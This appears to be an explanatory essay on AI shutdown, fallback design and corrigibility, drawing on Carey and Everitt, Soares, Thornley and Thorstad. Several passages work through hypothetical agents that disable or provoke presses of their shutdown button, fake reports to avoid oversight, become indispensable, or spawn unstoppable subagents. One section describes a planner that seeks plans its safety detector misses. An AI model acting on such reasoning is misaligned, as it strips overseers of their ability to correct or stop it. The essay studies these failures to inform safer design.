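Whether operators take alarms seriously will depend partly on how many are false. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 is catastrophic, and that a detector catches 99% of catastrophic plans but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million plans, it would on average catch 99 of the 100 catastrophic ones and raise 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 102 would be real. A person who spent ten minutes on each alarm would need almost 1,700 hours to check them all.

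The operators would be tempted to make the detector less sensitive. Suppose this cuts false alarms to 0.1% of harmless plans, but the detector then catches only 90% of catastrophic plans. False alarms would fall from 9,999 to about 1,000, but 10 catastrophic plans would get through instead of 1.

The original detector approves 989,902 plans, and only one of them is catastrophic. If the system picked an approved plan at random, the risk would be about one in 990,000. The risk is higher with a planner because it looks for the plan with the highest score, and the flamethrower outscored picking by hand because the objective was wrong.

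Take the bad case where every catastrophic plan scores higher than every harmless one, and the planner keeps searching until it has the best plan that passes. It will choose a catastrophe if even one has slipped through. If the detector's misses are independent, the probability of this after N plans is

1 − (1 − 0.0001 × 0.01)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−N/1,000,000).

That comes to about 1% for 10,000 plans, 63% for a million and over 99.99% for ten million. Cutting the detector's miss rate by a factor of 100 would help a great deal, but searching 100 times as many plans would cancel the improvement. A more capable system will generally be able to search more plans.

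This is a good reason to stop at the first alarm, as Gillen's agent does, instead of moving on to the next plan. In the same bad case, the agent tests only its top-scoring plan, which is catastrophic. The detector catches that plan 99% of the time, so the risk is 1% however many plans the planner considered. This advantage disappears if the developers patch the goal and restart after every alarm. If each new version still favoured a catastrophe, the chance that at least one catastrophic plan had got through would reach 63% after 100 rounds.

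All these figures assume that the detector misses plans by chance. A planner that knows how the detector works can look for plans it would miss, so a 99% success rate on ordinary plans is little evidence that the detector would catch that planner's plans. John Wentworth says in *Why Agent Foundations?* that proxies which seem roughly fine break down under a lot of optimisation, and the detector's verdict is such a proxy for safety.

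Another way to limit the damage is to stop optimising early, on the assumption that the written goal is within some known distance of the true one. A commenter on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* objected that this assumption fails in the worst cases. When the British paid a bounty for dead snakes, people began farming them. The number of dead snakes had been a sensible measure until then, but once there were snake farms it no longer approximated what the British wanted, and a safety margin based on the earlier period would have been useless.

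### Training a model to fall back

Gillen's scheme also requires that engineers can find the AI's planner and world model, and understand the AI well enough to edit it. Today's language models don't divide so clearly into these parts. Gillen thought current models didn't really produce the extreme solutions he was worried about. A commenter disagreed, describing a game of Minecraft in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was asked to collect wood and took it from someone's house. Gillen suspected that the model just hadn't seen enough of what was going on.

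Developers can instead train a model to fall back, without programming a test or labelling which tasks are too hard. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training makes better-rewarded behaviour more likely. They gave a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and c, a value between 0 and 1, for taking a safe fallback. An attempt with success probability p has an average reward of p, so the model gets more reward on average by falling back whenever p is below c.

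The first test of this was in a maze game called SafeMaze. A small neural network can head for a goal that is always reachable within 50 steps, or follow a clear passage to a nearby safe square. Hitting a wall or running out of time counts as an error. With c set at 0.4, two standard training methods taught the network to go to the safe square every time, and within a few training steps it stopped solving mazes. At c = 0.1 it stopped using the safe square. Only a narrow range around 0.2 gave a mixture of the two behaviors.

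The standard methods, known as policy gradients, adjust the network in whichever direction raises its average reward:

average reward = p(success) + c × p(fallback).

Early in training the network solved only about a fifth of the mazes, so a certain reward of 0.4 was better than a 20% chance of a reward of 1, and training pushed it towards the safe square. It then got stuck choosing that square, because the push towards any outcome is proportional to how often that outcome already happens. If the network succeeded only once in 1,000 attempts, the push towards success would have a weight of just (1 − 0.4) × 0.001 = 0.0006, even though learning the maze would have earned it more reward.

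Arora and colleagues replaced the average reward with a different quantity to maximise:

(1 − c) × log p(success) + c × log(1 − p(error)).

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the rarer success becomes, the more each success counts. This cancels the factor of 0.001, and the weight of the push becomes 0.6. In practice the method gives extra weight to the few successes in a batch of attempts, so it needs at least one success in the batch to work. At c = 0.8, the network still collapsed into always using the fallback when it made 16 or 32 attempts per maze, but not when it made 64.

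They then trained two small language models on mathematics problems. The models could fall back on "I don't know", and a sentence in each prompt set how cautious they should be. On AIME, a hard American school competition, the most cautious setting cut the larger model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and its success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. The model must therefore have declined at least 73% of the problems, and at least a third of the answers it gave must have been wrong.

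Some of this caution carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, which includes many unanswerable questions, the model's score for declining the right questions rose from 0.472 at a low caution setting to 0.677 at the highest. A comparable model with ordinary instruction training scored 0.590.

The fallback improved performance in Minesweeper, where revealing a mine ends the game. A model trained only to win won 67.4% of its games and hit a mine in 17.0%. A model trained with a fallback reward of c = 0.5 won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. The model without a fallback reward made most of its mistakes late in the game, when a safe move that wouldn't win earned nothing but a gamble might win.

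These experiments are good evidence that a model can learn to stop when it is likely to fail, and that developers have to balance the reward for the fallback carefully against the reward for the task. Avoiding catastrophes would require much finer judgement. If an error scored −1,000 points instead of 0, with c still at 0.4, the model should attempt a task only if its chance of success was above 1,000.4/1,001, or about 99.94%. It would have to tell a risk of one in 1,000 from a risk of one in 2,000. Developers also couldn't train this judgement by letting the model learn from causing catastrophes, the way it learned from hitting mines.

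A more basic difference is that in every one of these tasks, a program checked whether the model had succeeded, and the model learned to predict when it would fail. The gardener with the flamethrower meets its objective, so a program scoring its attempts by that objective would record a success, and training would make it more likely to use the flamethrower.

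## Whether there is a safe state to fall back to

The network in SafeMaze always had a safe square within reach, and a language model that answers "I don't know" leaves nothing half finished. An AI that acts in the world may have no such safe option. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked what an AI should do if it receives a shutdown signal after it has started constructing a building. It may endanger people nearby if it stops controlling its heavy machinery at once, but taking down the unfinished building would require parts of the AI to stay active for hours or days.

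### Four ways to stop

A fallback could leave the system in any of these states:

- Full shutdown: the AI's program ends and its machines lose power.
- Doing nothing further: the program keeps running but starts no new actions.
- Pausing to ask: the AI keeps things as they are until a person answers.
- Continuing with reduced powers: the AI does only what prevents an accident.

If a hospital robot's safe mode triggers while it is lifting a patient out of bed, a full shutdown might make its arms go limp and drop the patient, or lock its brakes and leave the patient hanging. "Doing nothing further" is ambiguous, because a motor may have to keep working to hold a weight. If it means making no new movements, the patient is safe until they slip or the battery runs low. Asking for instructions works if a nurse is in the room, but the robot needs a default in case nobody answers. The best option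 is to reduce its powers so it can only lower the patient onto the bed and then switch off. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, warns that an immediate stop may be unsafe for a robot carrying a person, and lists stable support and safe unloading among the alternatives.

Suppose an AI agent is halfway through replacing the control software of a region's electricity network. Half the substations respond to the old commands and half to the new ones, and only the agent can keep the two halves balanced. Shutting the agent down completely would cause a blackout. Having it take no further action would also cause one as soon as demand changed, because nobody would adjust the supply. If the agent pauses to ask the operators, it must keep balancing the network while they work out what it was doing. Reducing its powers again seems best, so that it can balance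 the network but not convert any more substations.

A safe mode that keeps the power grid running leaves an AI with a suspect plan in control of the region's electricity. Engineers can check that a robot able only to lower its arms won't do much harm, but an AI that can balance a grid can also black it out or send electricity wherever its plan requires. The fallback that best prevents an accident may therefore leave the AI able to continue with a catastrophic plan.

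The safe state doesn't have to be harmless. A regional blackout would be justified if it prevented human extinction. But with the detector described earlier, the operators would black out the region unnecessarily about 101 times for every real catastrophe they stopped. They would probably disable the safe mode after far fewer false alarms than that.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

A fail-safe design goes into a harmless state when something breaks. For example, air pressure holds a train's brakes off, so a burst hose makes the train stop. A fail-operational design keeps its essential functions going after a fault, because stopping immediately would be dangerous. Airliners have backup flight computers for this reason. The hospital robot needs both, because it must keep supporting the patient until they are on the bed, and it can safely lose power only after that.

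The robot survey recommends that balance, load support and braking keep working locally when the network connection fails. It also recommends that a robot accept a task only if it has the resources to recover safely, not just to finish when all goes well.

Automated vehicles combine the two approaches. Stopping dead in the fast lane isn't safe, so a car may have to keep driving for a while to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), part of the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip can't continue. How a vehicle reaches it depends on the fault and the surroundings, as two examples in Connected Automated Driving's glossary entry *minimal risk condition* show. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might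 pull onto the hard shoulder, slow gently to a stop and turn on its hazard lights. A slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser distance sensor) might halt immediately.

Cars also have a default for requests that nobody answers. *Classification of Minimal Risk Maneuver for Automated Driving* (Yoshino, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2022) explains that a partly automated car can ask its driver to take over, and if the driver doesn't respond, the car brings itself to a stop.

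Even for cars, it is hard to write a general rule for what counts as a safe stop. A United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Under the guidance proposed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a vehicle should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on, which might be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that in April, while the rules were still in draft, the engineering association SAE pointed out that the text did not define an unsafe place to stop or require a report when a vehicle stopped in one.

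### Hazards that nobody has listed

These designs depend on engineers knowing what can go wrong. Slides by SAE International on the website of NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, describe a typical procedure. Engineers list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could cause them. They then draw a diagram of what controls what, look for control actions that would create a hazard, and write safety constraints to rule those actions out. If they leave a hazard off the list, they won't write a constraint for it.

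Manufacturers keep the list manageable by limiting the conditions, such as road type and weather, in which a vehicle may drive itself. Even so, the international standards body ISO (2020) includes scenarios "currently not known" among the key challenges in testing automated vehicles.

A superintelligence would be valuable largely because it could find plans that people would never think of, so its engineers couldn't work out in advance what would happen if each plan stopped halfway. They know that a half-converted electricity network is dangerous, but they might not know whether a half-finished change to the genes of a wild species is too.

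Designers could require plans to include safe stopping points. The robot survey recommends that plans preserve stable intermediate states and reversible actions, so that a robot doesn't reach a position it can't safely continue from. The network agent could convert one substation at a time and keep the old software ready to run, which would let the operators take over between any two steps. The operators could test a stopping point by stopping there for a day. They wouldn't have to understand the whole plan, only judge whether the state of the world at that point was acceptable to them.

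Dividing a plan into stages with pauses between them would make it slower, and a day's pause wouldn't reveal a danger that took months to appear. Some useful plans can't be divided this way at all, just as surgeons can't leave most operations half finished overnight.

### Three conditions for a safe shutdown

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, made the safe state part of a mathematical guarantee. In their model, a shutdown problem has five steps:

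1. The AI makes a decision, D₁. This can affect what people know and how hard the AI will be to stop.
2. A person decides whether to request a shutdown. The variable H is 0 if they do.
3. The AI makes another decision, D₂, such as whether to comply.
4. The system shuts down or keeps going. The variable S is 0 only if the AI and all of its subagents have shut down.
5. People experience the outcome, which has a value to them of U. A value of 0 is neutral.

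The model separates D₂ from S because an AI might decide to comply but be unable to, for example if it has created subagents that won't stop. A person might also shut the AI down whatever it decides.

Carey and Everitt call an AI "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If a person requests a shutdown, the system is certain to shut down. The "do" means that this holds even for requests the person would not normally have made.
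- Vigilance: the AI ensures that people request a shutdown whenever, given what they know, the expected value of letting it continue is lower than that of shutting it down.
- Caution: E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. If the system shuts down, the expected outcome is no worse than neutral.

An AI that meets all three conditions has an expected value of at least zero for people. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, vigilance ensures a request to stop, and obedience ensures that the system complies. In every other situation, what the AI does is at least as good on average as stopping. So E[U] is at least as large as E[U_{S=0}], which is at least zero because of caution.

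An invented example shows why the guarantee needs all three conditions. Suppose the network agent's plan is equally likely to be good, with a value of 10 to the public, or bad, with a value of −30. Shutting down normally has a value of 0. The table shows the outcome when the agent meets every condition and when it breaks one.

| What the agent does | Good plan | Bad plan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
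| Meets all three conditions | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Ignores the request (no obedience) | 10 | −30 | −10 |
| Fakes its reports, so no request comes (no vigilance) | 10 | −30 | −10 |
| Makes its shutdown cost 20 (no caution) | 10 | −20 | −5 |
| Makes its shutdown cost 40 (no caution) | 10 | −30 | −10 |

In the last row, the operators know the plan is bad and the agent would obey them. But they would lose 40 by stopping it and 30 by letting it continue, so they sensibly let it continue. Carey and Everitt added caution to close this loophole, which lets an AI avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. The operators could protect themselves against faked reports by shutting the agent down every time, but they would then average 0 instead of 5.

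Carey and Everitt describe a cautious agent as one that people can always shut down without harm, but the formula for caution only requires shutdown to be harmless on average. If shutting down has a value of 1 in 99 cases out of 100 and −50 in the remaining case, the average is 0.49 and the agent passes. The remaining case could be the one where the robot is holding the patient. To ensure that shutdown is never harmful, a designer would have to apply the condition to each situation separately.

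An AI that triggers its own fallback also needs to be cautious. Carey and Everitt call an AI "shutdown aligned" if it stops in every situation where a vigilant person would tell it to, whether or not anyone does. If such an AI is also cautious, it offers the same guarantee without constant supervision, but people have less control over it. In one of their examples, a chatbot manipulates its user and disobeys their instructions, yet works out what the user wants and shuts down when it should. If the user's wishes changed and they simply wanted the chatbot to obey, it would fail them, whereas a shutdown-instructable AI would still obey.

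Vigilance and caution both refer to U, the real value of outcomes to people. Designers who could write U down would have much less need for the shutdown, just as they would if they could define catastrophe. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest approximations, such as penalising large or irreversible side effects, which doesn't require knowing everything that people value. They expect existing methods to fall short sometimes, particularly because the guarantee requires vigilance with probability exactly 1.

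### What has to stop

Suppose the network agent has installed its own software in 200 substations, copied itself to a backup site and hired a contractor to fit new equipment next month. All of this will continue if the operators end the original program. Carey and Everitt point out that switching off an advanced system may be dangerous, for example if it runs an electricity network, or may achieve nothing if it has outsourced its work to other agents. They say a shutdown would ideally end the AI's influence on the world and responsibly return control to the user.

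For a solution to the shutdown problem, Soares and colleagues require, among other things, that an agent build subagents and successors only if those also obey shutdown commands. The subagents and successors must follow the same rule, or an obedient subagent could build a disobedient one.

Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes the software for the heavy machinery on a construction site. The machines should stop safely when someone presses the shutdown button, but writing this feature takes time and computing power that the agent could use for the building. Unless it is designed to value the feature more than the extra building work, the agent has a reason to leave it out. Designers also can't simply tell the agent to put preserving its shutdown behaviour above everything else, because it might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still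 shut down.

Large numbers of subagents make a complete shutdown harder. If each of 100 subagents has a 99.9% chance of receiving and obeying the command, independently of the others, the chance that at least one keeps running is 1 − 0.999^100, or nearly 10%. Any subagent that does might restart the rest.

Designers could instead give each subagent permission to act only for a short time, so that it stops unless someone renews the permission. The robot survey similarly recommends that a robot lose the abilities that depend on a remote connection when the connection fails or its authorisation expires. A time limit works when a command is lost, but not when a subagent ignores the limit. Each subagent also needs its own safe state, so that a crane, for example, doesn't drop its load when its permission expires.

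### When people depend on the system

Shutting down an AI can become harmful even without any scheming by the AI, because an organisation that relies on it may dismiss the people who used to do the work and scrap their equipment. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) examines this problem in British financial firms. It calls a firm's dependence on an AI "substitutable" if the firm could switch to another model or provider with acceptable effort, "degradable" if it could go back to a reduced service or a manual process, and "irreducible" if losing the AI would mean losing the service.

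In one of Shelby's invented cases, a firm monitors payments with fixed rules, then replaces them with a machine-learning model. If it has scrapped the rules and has no other method, its dependence on the model is irreducible. In another case, a firm uses a chatbot to answer customers and keeps enough contact-centre staff to take over. The danger is that the firm will cut the staff to save money while its records still list them as the fallback, which Shelby would then call "fictional".

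The problem is worse when many organisations rely on the same AI. Each might plan to hire temporary staff if the AI stopped, but there wouldn't be enough if every organisation needed them on the same day. Shelby warns that firms can't see the full extent of a dependence they share with others. If hospitals, banks and electricity companies all relied on one superintelligence, its operators would have to weigh the certain harm of shutting it down against a catastrophe that might not happen.

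In the network agent example, if shutting down causes no loss, the operators should stop the agent once they think its plan has more than a 25% chance of being bad. If the loss is 20, they should wait until the chance is above 75%. If the loss is 40, they should let the agent continue even when they are certain the plan is bad, so the shutdown button is useless even though the agent never resisted.

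Rehearsals can make a shutdown less disruptive. The operators could run the network without the AI several times a year, using only the people and equipment they would have in an emergency. Rehearsals cost money every year, and people will be tempted to skip them when nothing has gone wrong for a long time. They also work only if people can run the service without the AI. Where a firm can't create a fallback, Shelby recommends that it plan how to leave the provider and, where feasible, redesign its systems so that another provider's model can take over. With superintelligence, though, a replacement might share the fault that made the shutdown necessary.

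The operators could also shut the AI down in stages. They might first remove its ability to create subagents, change its own code or start new work. They could then hand its tasks to people or simpler machines, one group of substations at a time, and finally turn off its power. This would avoid the blackout if the AI was faulty but cooperative. A hostile superintelligence could use that time to copy itself or persuade someone to stop the process. The operators would then have to cut its power immediately and accept the blackout, so they should rehearse the blackout too.

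## Why a capable agent might interfere with its own shutdown

A capable agent might resist being shut down even when stopping it would do people no harm. Researchers who expect this argue that almost any objective gives an agent a reason to keep running, because it can usually achieve more of the objective if it does. They don't assume that the agent would be afraid of being switched off.

### The instrumental argument

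A robot sent to get coffee has staying switched on as an instrumental goal, even if it doesn't value its own existence, because it needs to be running to get the coffee. Omohundro made a version of this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made another in 2012. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, quotes a short form of it from the AI researcher Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

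The argument needs several premises:

1. The agent chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve its objective.
2. It expects to achieve more of that objective if it keeps running.
3. It knows that people might shut it down.
4. It can make a shutdown less likely, at a cost smaller than the benefit.
5. Nothing else it is trying to achieve outweighs that benefit.

If all five premises hold, the agent will try to prevent the shutdown. Bostrom claimed only that self-preservation helps with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so the second premise can have exceptions. For example, a robot that has already delivered the coffee may have nothing left to gain by staying on.

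The third and fourth premises are false of many existing systems. Thornley's example is MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. MuZero doesn't know that people could shut it down and couldn't stop them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. If an agent knows about its off-switch and can disable it, whether it shuts down also depends on what the agent is trying to do.

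The same reasoning applies to a fallback that pauses and asks for corrections. An agent that maximises a utility function will usually expect to score lower on that function if people replace the function with a different one. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid any conversation that might lead them to do so.

### Seven against nine

Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 points to an agent and shutdown is worth 0. There is a 30% chance that someone will press the shutdown button before the agent finishes. The agent is certain to succeed if it tries to disable the button, but it loses 1 point by doing so.

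Leave the button alone: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Disable the button: 10 − 1 = 9

An agent that maximises expected utility disables the button, and would do so at any cost below 3 points.

The designers might try to fix this by giving the agent points for shutting down when someone presses the button. If they give it 12 points, leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 12 = 10.6 points on average. If the agent can give up 1 point to guarantee a press, by pressing the button itself or getting someone else to, it gets 12 − 1 = 11 points. It now scores higher by causing its own shutdown than by leaving the button alone.

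| Agent's choice | Shutdown worth 0 | Shutdown worth 10 | Shutdown worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 7 | 10 | 10.6 |
| Disable it, at a cost of 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Bring about a press, at a cost of 1 | −1 | 9 | 11 |

An agent that seeks its own shutdown may be dangerous as well as useless. Soares and colleagues point out that if it can't reach its shutdown button, it might do something harmful on purpose so that people press the button.

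General proofs show that an agent will accept some loss to make a press of its shutdown button less likely if it values shutdown too little, or more likely if it values shutdown too much. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* uses a casino to show that this is ordinary expected-value reasoning. A gambler with an even chance of winning $100 or $10 expects $55. If the casino cuts the larger prize to $90 but raises the chance of winning it to 75%, the gambler expects $70 and should accept the change. If both prizes are $100, the gambler gains nothing by paying to change the odds.

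Equal values are hard to maintain, however. In the example, the agent leaves the button alone as long as shutdown is worth between about 6.7 and 11.4 points. If the agent loses 0.1 points by interfering instead of 1, this range shrinks to about 9.7 to 10.1. A more capable agent will probably find ways to interfere that lose it fewer points, so the designers have to set the value of shutdown more precisely as the agent improves.

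The value of the task can also change while the agent is working. Suppose the designers set the value of shutdown at 10, and the agent then finds a way to make the finished task worth 20. Leaving the button alone is now worth 17 to the agent, and disabling it is worth 19. If a setback instead cuts the task's value to 5, the agent expects 6.5 from leaving the button alone and 9 from getting it pressed.

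### What a corrigible agent has to do

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it meets at least four conditions. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the agent tends to repair it, or at least tells the programmers. It also preserves their ability to correct it as it changes itself and builds other systems.

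For the shutdown button, they turned this into five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal objective as well as it can.

None of the proposals that Soares and colleagues examined met all five of their criteria. A fixed reward for shutting down gives the agent a reason to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button unless the designers set the reward correctly and keep it correct. Designers could also penalize the agent for deceiving people or blocking the button, but it would still benefit from changing its programmers' minds, so it would have a reason to search for methods that the definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare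 this to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread. Even if they expected the search to fail, they would rather build a system that never runs it. They also thought that an agent uncertain about its goal could still resist correction if its designers had made a mistake in how it learns the goal.

One proposal adapts Stuart Armstrong's idea of utility indifference. It keeps adjusting the value the agent assigns to shutdown so that it equals the value the agent would expect if nobody pressed the shutdown button. The agent then shuts down when told to and won't sacrifice any of its normal objective just to change the chance of a press. But it also won't sacrifice anything to make sure its subagents can be shut down. If its construction machines can't shut down safely, the adjustment makes up for any loss this would otherwise cause the agent.

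Utility indifference can also give the agent a reason to press its own shutdown button. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5 points. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, when the agent gets 10 points. Utility indifference makes shutdown worth 10 points as well, so the agent builds the arm because it then expects 10 points however the coin lands. An agent that can't reach its button might commit to doing something destructive after any bad luck, so that people would shut it down.

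Soares and colleagues thought a different kind of reasoning might remove the incentive to build the arm. The problem with subagents seemed harder to fix, because two of the requirements conflict. The agent must keep its subagents stoppable, which takes effort, but it must also pursue its normal objective as well as it can until someone presses the button, which leaves no effort to spare.

### From a preference about shutdown to interference

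These results apply to agents that maximise expected utility, but Thornley proved three theorems that cover a wider class. He uses "trajectory" for a sequence of states and actions, and "lottery" for a set of possible trajectories with the probability that the agent gives to each. By his definition, an agent prefers one lottery to another if it acts as if it does, whether or not it has any feelings about them.

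An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. If it is indifferent, any improvement to one option makes it prefer the improved option. If it has a preferential gap, some improvements still leave it without a preference. For example, a person who can't decide between two very different jobs may still be undecided after one employer adds £50 to the salary.

The First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. The agent believes the probability of a press is g if it leaves the button alone, f if it tries to prevent a press, and h if it tries to cause one, with f < g < h. Its choice affects only this probability. P is the lottery it faces if someone presses the button, and U is the lottery if nobody does.

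The theorem makes six assumptions:

- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what other options it has.
- Backward Induction: it predicts what it would choose at the next step and uses the prediction to evaluate its actions now.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: if two trajectories differ only in whether it tried to interfere with the button, it is indifferent between them.
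- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if it is indifferent between X and Y, moving probability from one to the other makes no difference to it. For example, it is indifferent between 0.1X + 0.4Y + 0.5Z and 0.3X + 0.2Y + 0.5Z.
- Transitivity: if it finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
- Better Chances: it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y to a lower one.

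If such an agent prefers U to P, it will reliably try to prevent a press. If it prefers P to U, it will reliably try to cause one. To see why, compare its three options:

Prevent: fP + (1 − f)U

Leave: gP + (1 − g)U

Cause: hP + (1 − h)U

An agent that prefers U to P will try to prevent a press, by Better Chances, because trying to prevent it makes U most likely. The two indifference assumptions ensure that the agent values U the same however it comes about, and likewise for P. The agent doesn't need a utility function for this result, only a preference for one outcome over the other.

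### Why a useful agent has such a preference

The First Theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference between U and P, but the Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent will often have such a preference. The Second Theorem assumes Option Set Independence and Transitivity, as the First does, and adds Completeness. Completeness says that for any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one at least as good as the other, which rules out preferential gaps.

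Suppose the agent has no preference between X and Y. With "A ≻ B" meaning that the agent prefers A to B, the theorem says that for any other lottery Z:

if Z ≻ X, then Z ≻ Y

if X ≻ Z, then Y ≻ Z

The same holds with X and Y swapped. Because the agent's preferences have no gaps, it must be indifferent between X and Y, so anything it prefers to one it also prefers to the other.

Thornley applies this to an agent that discovers facts. To be useful, the agent must generally prefer finding more facts to finding fewer when the time before shutdown is the same. Suppose there are six short trajectories, in which it finds from 0 to 5 facts, and six long ones with the same range. If it has no preference between 3 facts on a short trajectory and 4 on a long one, it must prefer 5 facts on a long one to 3 on a short one. For each short trajectory, there is therefore at most one long trajectory for which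 the agent has no preference between the two. This means it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs of short and long trajectories.

In the other 30 or more pairs, the agent prefers one trajectory and may be able to make it more likely by interfering with the button. It won't necessarily prefer the long one, since an agent might well rank 5 facts and an early shutdown above 1 fact and a late one. But the more finely it distinguishes good work from bad, the more often it will care about when it shuts down.

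### What patience adds

Interfering with a button takes time and energy, so an agent might prefer to avoid shutdown but not find it worth the trouble. The Third Theorem concerns how much the agent would give up to interfere. Thornley writes a trajectory as a list of the utility the agent gets at each step, so ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ means 6 at the first step, 2 at the second and then shutdown.

The theorem assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. It also assumes Pareto Indifference, which says that the agent is indifferent between two trajectories if they have the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown. The last assumption is patience. In its simplest form, for an agent that gets i now and j later, this means

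⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ ≻ ⟨i, j⟩ ≻ ⟨i + e, j − le⟩.

The agent will give up e now to gain ke later, and it won't take an extra e now if that means losing le later. From these assumptions it follows that at least one of these preferences holds:

⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ ≻ ⟨i, shutdown⟩

⟨i, shutdown⟩ ≻ ⟨i + e, j − le⟩

An agent with the upper preference accepts less now to avoid a later shutdown, while one with the lower preference passes up an extra e now to cause a later shutdown. The proof compares ⟨i, j⟩ with ⟨i, shutdown⟩. By completeness, the agent must consider one of them at least as good as the other. If carrying on is at least as good, the patient trade makes carrying on better still. If shutting down is at least as good, it is better than carrying on after a bad trade.

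For example, a useful fact-discovering agent should be patient enough to prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first. If it is also indifferent between shutting down now and shutting down after one more step in which it finds nothing, then it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩. It would give up 50 facts, along with the resources it would have used to find them, to prevent a shutdown at the second step.

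Designers could make the agent impatient by rewarding early results more than late ones. It would then give up less to control its shutdown button but would also be worse at long projects. Thornley says this approach depends on whether people can make interference require a bigger sacrifice than the agent would ever accept.

### Whether training could remove the problem

The theorems apply only to agents that satisfy their assumptions, so Thornley uses them to look for an assumption that designers could make an agent violate. He doubts that an agent without Backward Induction would be much use, because it wouldn't think even one step ahead. Better Chances seems necessary for acting sensibly under uncertainty. He thought Completeness was worth exploring, and later proposed a design without it.

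Developers could try to break Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation by training the agent to dislike interfering with the button. For example, they could put the agent in a setting where it can block a person's way to the button, and give it a lower reward whenever it does. Thornley worries that the agent might learn only to avoid blocking people, and still use misleading arguments, build a decoy button or create copies of itself that ignore the real one. Developers could train against each method they thought of, but they couldn't tell whether the agent had learned a general aversion or a list of specific ones. Thornley also worries that the aversion might be too weak, so that it could hold throughout training and then give way when the agent found an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goal.

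These worries don't show that the training would fail. They show that nobody could yet be confident it had worked.

### Thorstad's reply

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts that the First Theorem follows from its assumptions but denies that it shows what arguments about existential risk need. Those arguments concern existential catastrophes, such as human extinction, so the important question is whether an agent would refuse or try to prevent shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to one. An agent that ignores a request to stop working on a spreadsheet might still obey when a catastrophe is at stake. Thorstad also drops the requirement that an agent never bring about its own shutdown, because an agent that is about to cause a catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to stop it.

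Thorstad thinks the instrumental argument relies too heavily on considering one goal at a time. An agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want. Staying switched on might help with one goal and conflict with others, so whether the agent resists shutdown depends on how much weight each has. A catastrophe would also ruin many goals, since a robot that fetches coffee for its owner needs an owner and an agent that runs a shoe shop needs customers. To conclude that such agents would resist shutdown even when about to cause a catastrophe, we would have to assume that they put no value on people's welfare and wishes, or that their other goals often outweigh the catastrophe. Thorstad calls these strong premises and says nobody has supported them well enough.

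Thorstad's reply to the First Theorem starts with his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when he asks. The dog would rather eat it than leave it, but once he has asked, it would rather drop it. Thorstad says the theorem describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to shut down. He adds an earlier step to the model, in which a person may ask the agent to shut down.

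A shutdown request gives the agent information about the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the agent values finishing its task at 10 points, a catastrophe at −1,000 and shutting down at 0. If it thinks the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, it expects 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 8.99 from carrying on, so it prefers to continue. An urgent request might raise its estimate to 5%. It then expects 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5 from carrying on, so it prefers to shut down.

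The request to stop also makes interference a form of disobedience. An agent that respects people's wishes may have no objection to altering the button when nobody has asked it for anything, but would rather not do so after being told to stop. This preference violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, even though nobody trained the agent to avoid interfering with buttons. Thorstad argues that developers would need to train that specific aversion only if the agent were already disposed to cause catastrophes and resist requests to stop. He agrees that it may be hard to build an agent that always does what people want, but he thinks an agent that sometimes disobeys is very different from one that destroys humanity after an emphatic warning.

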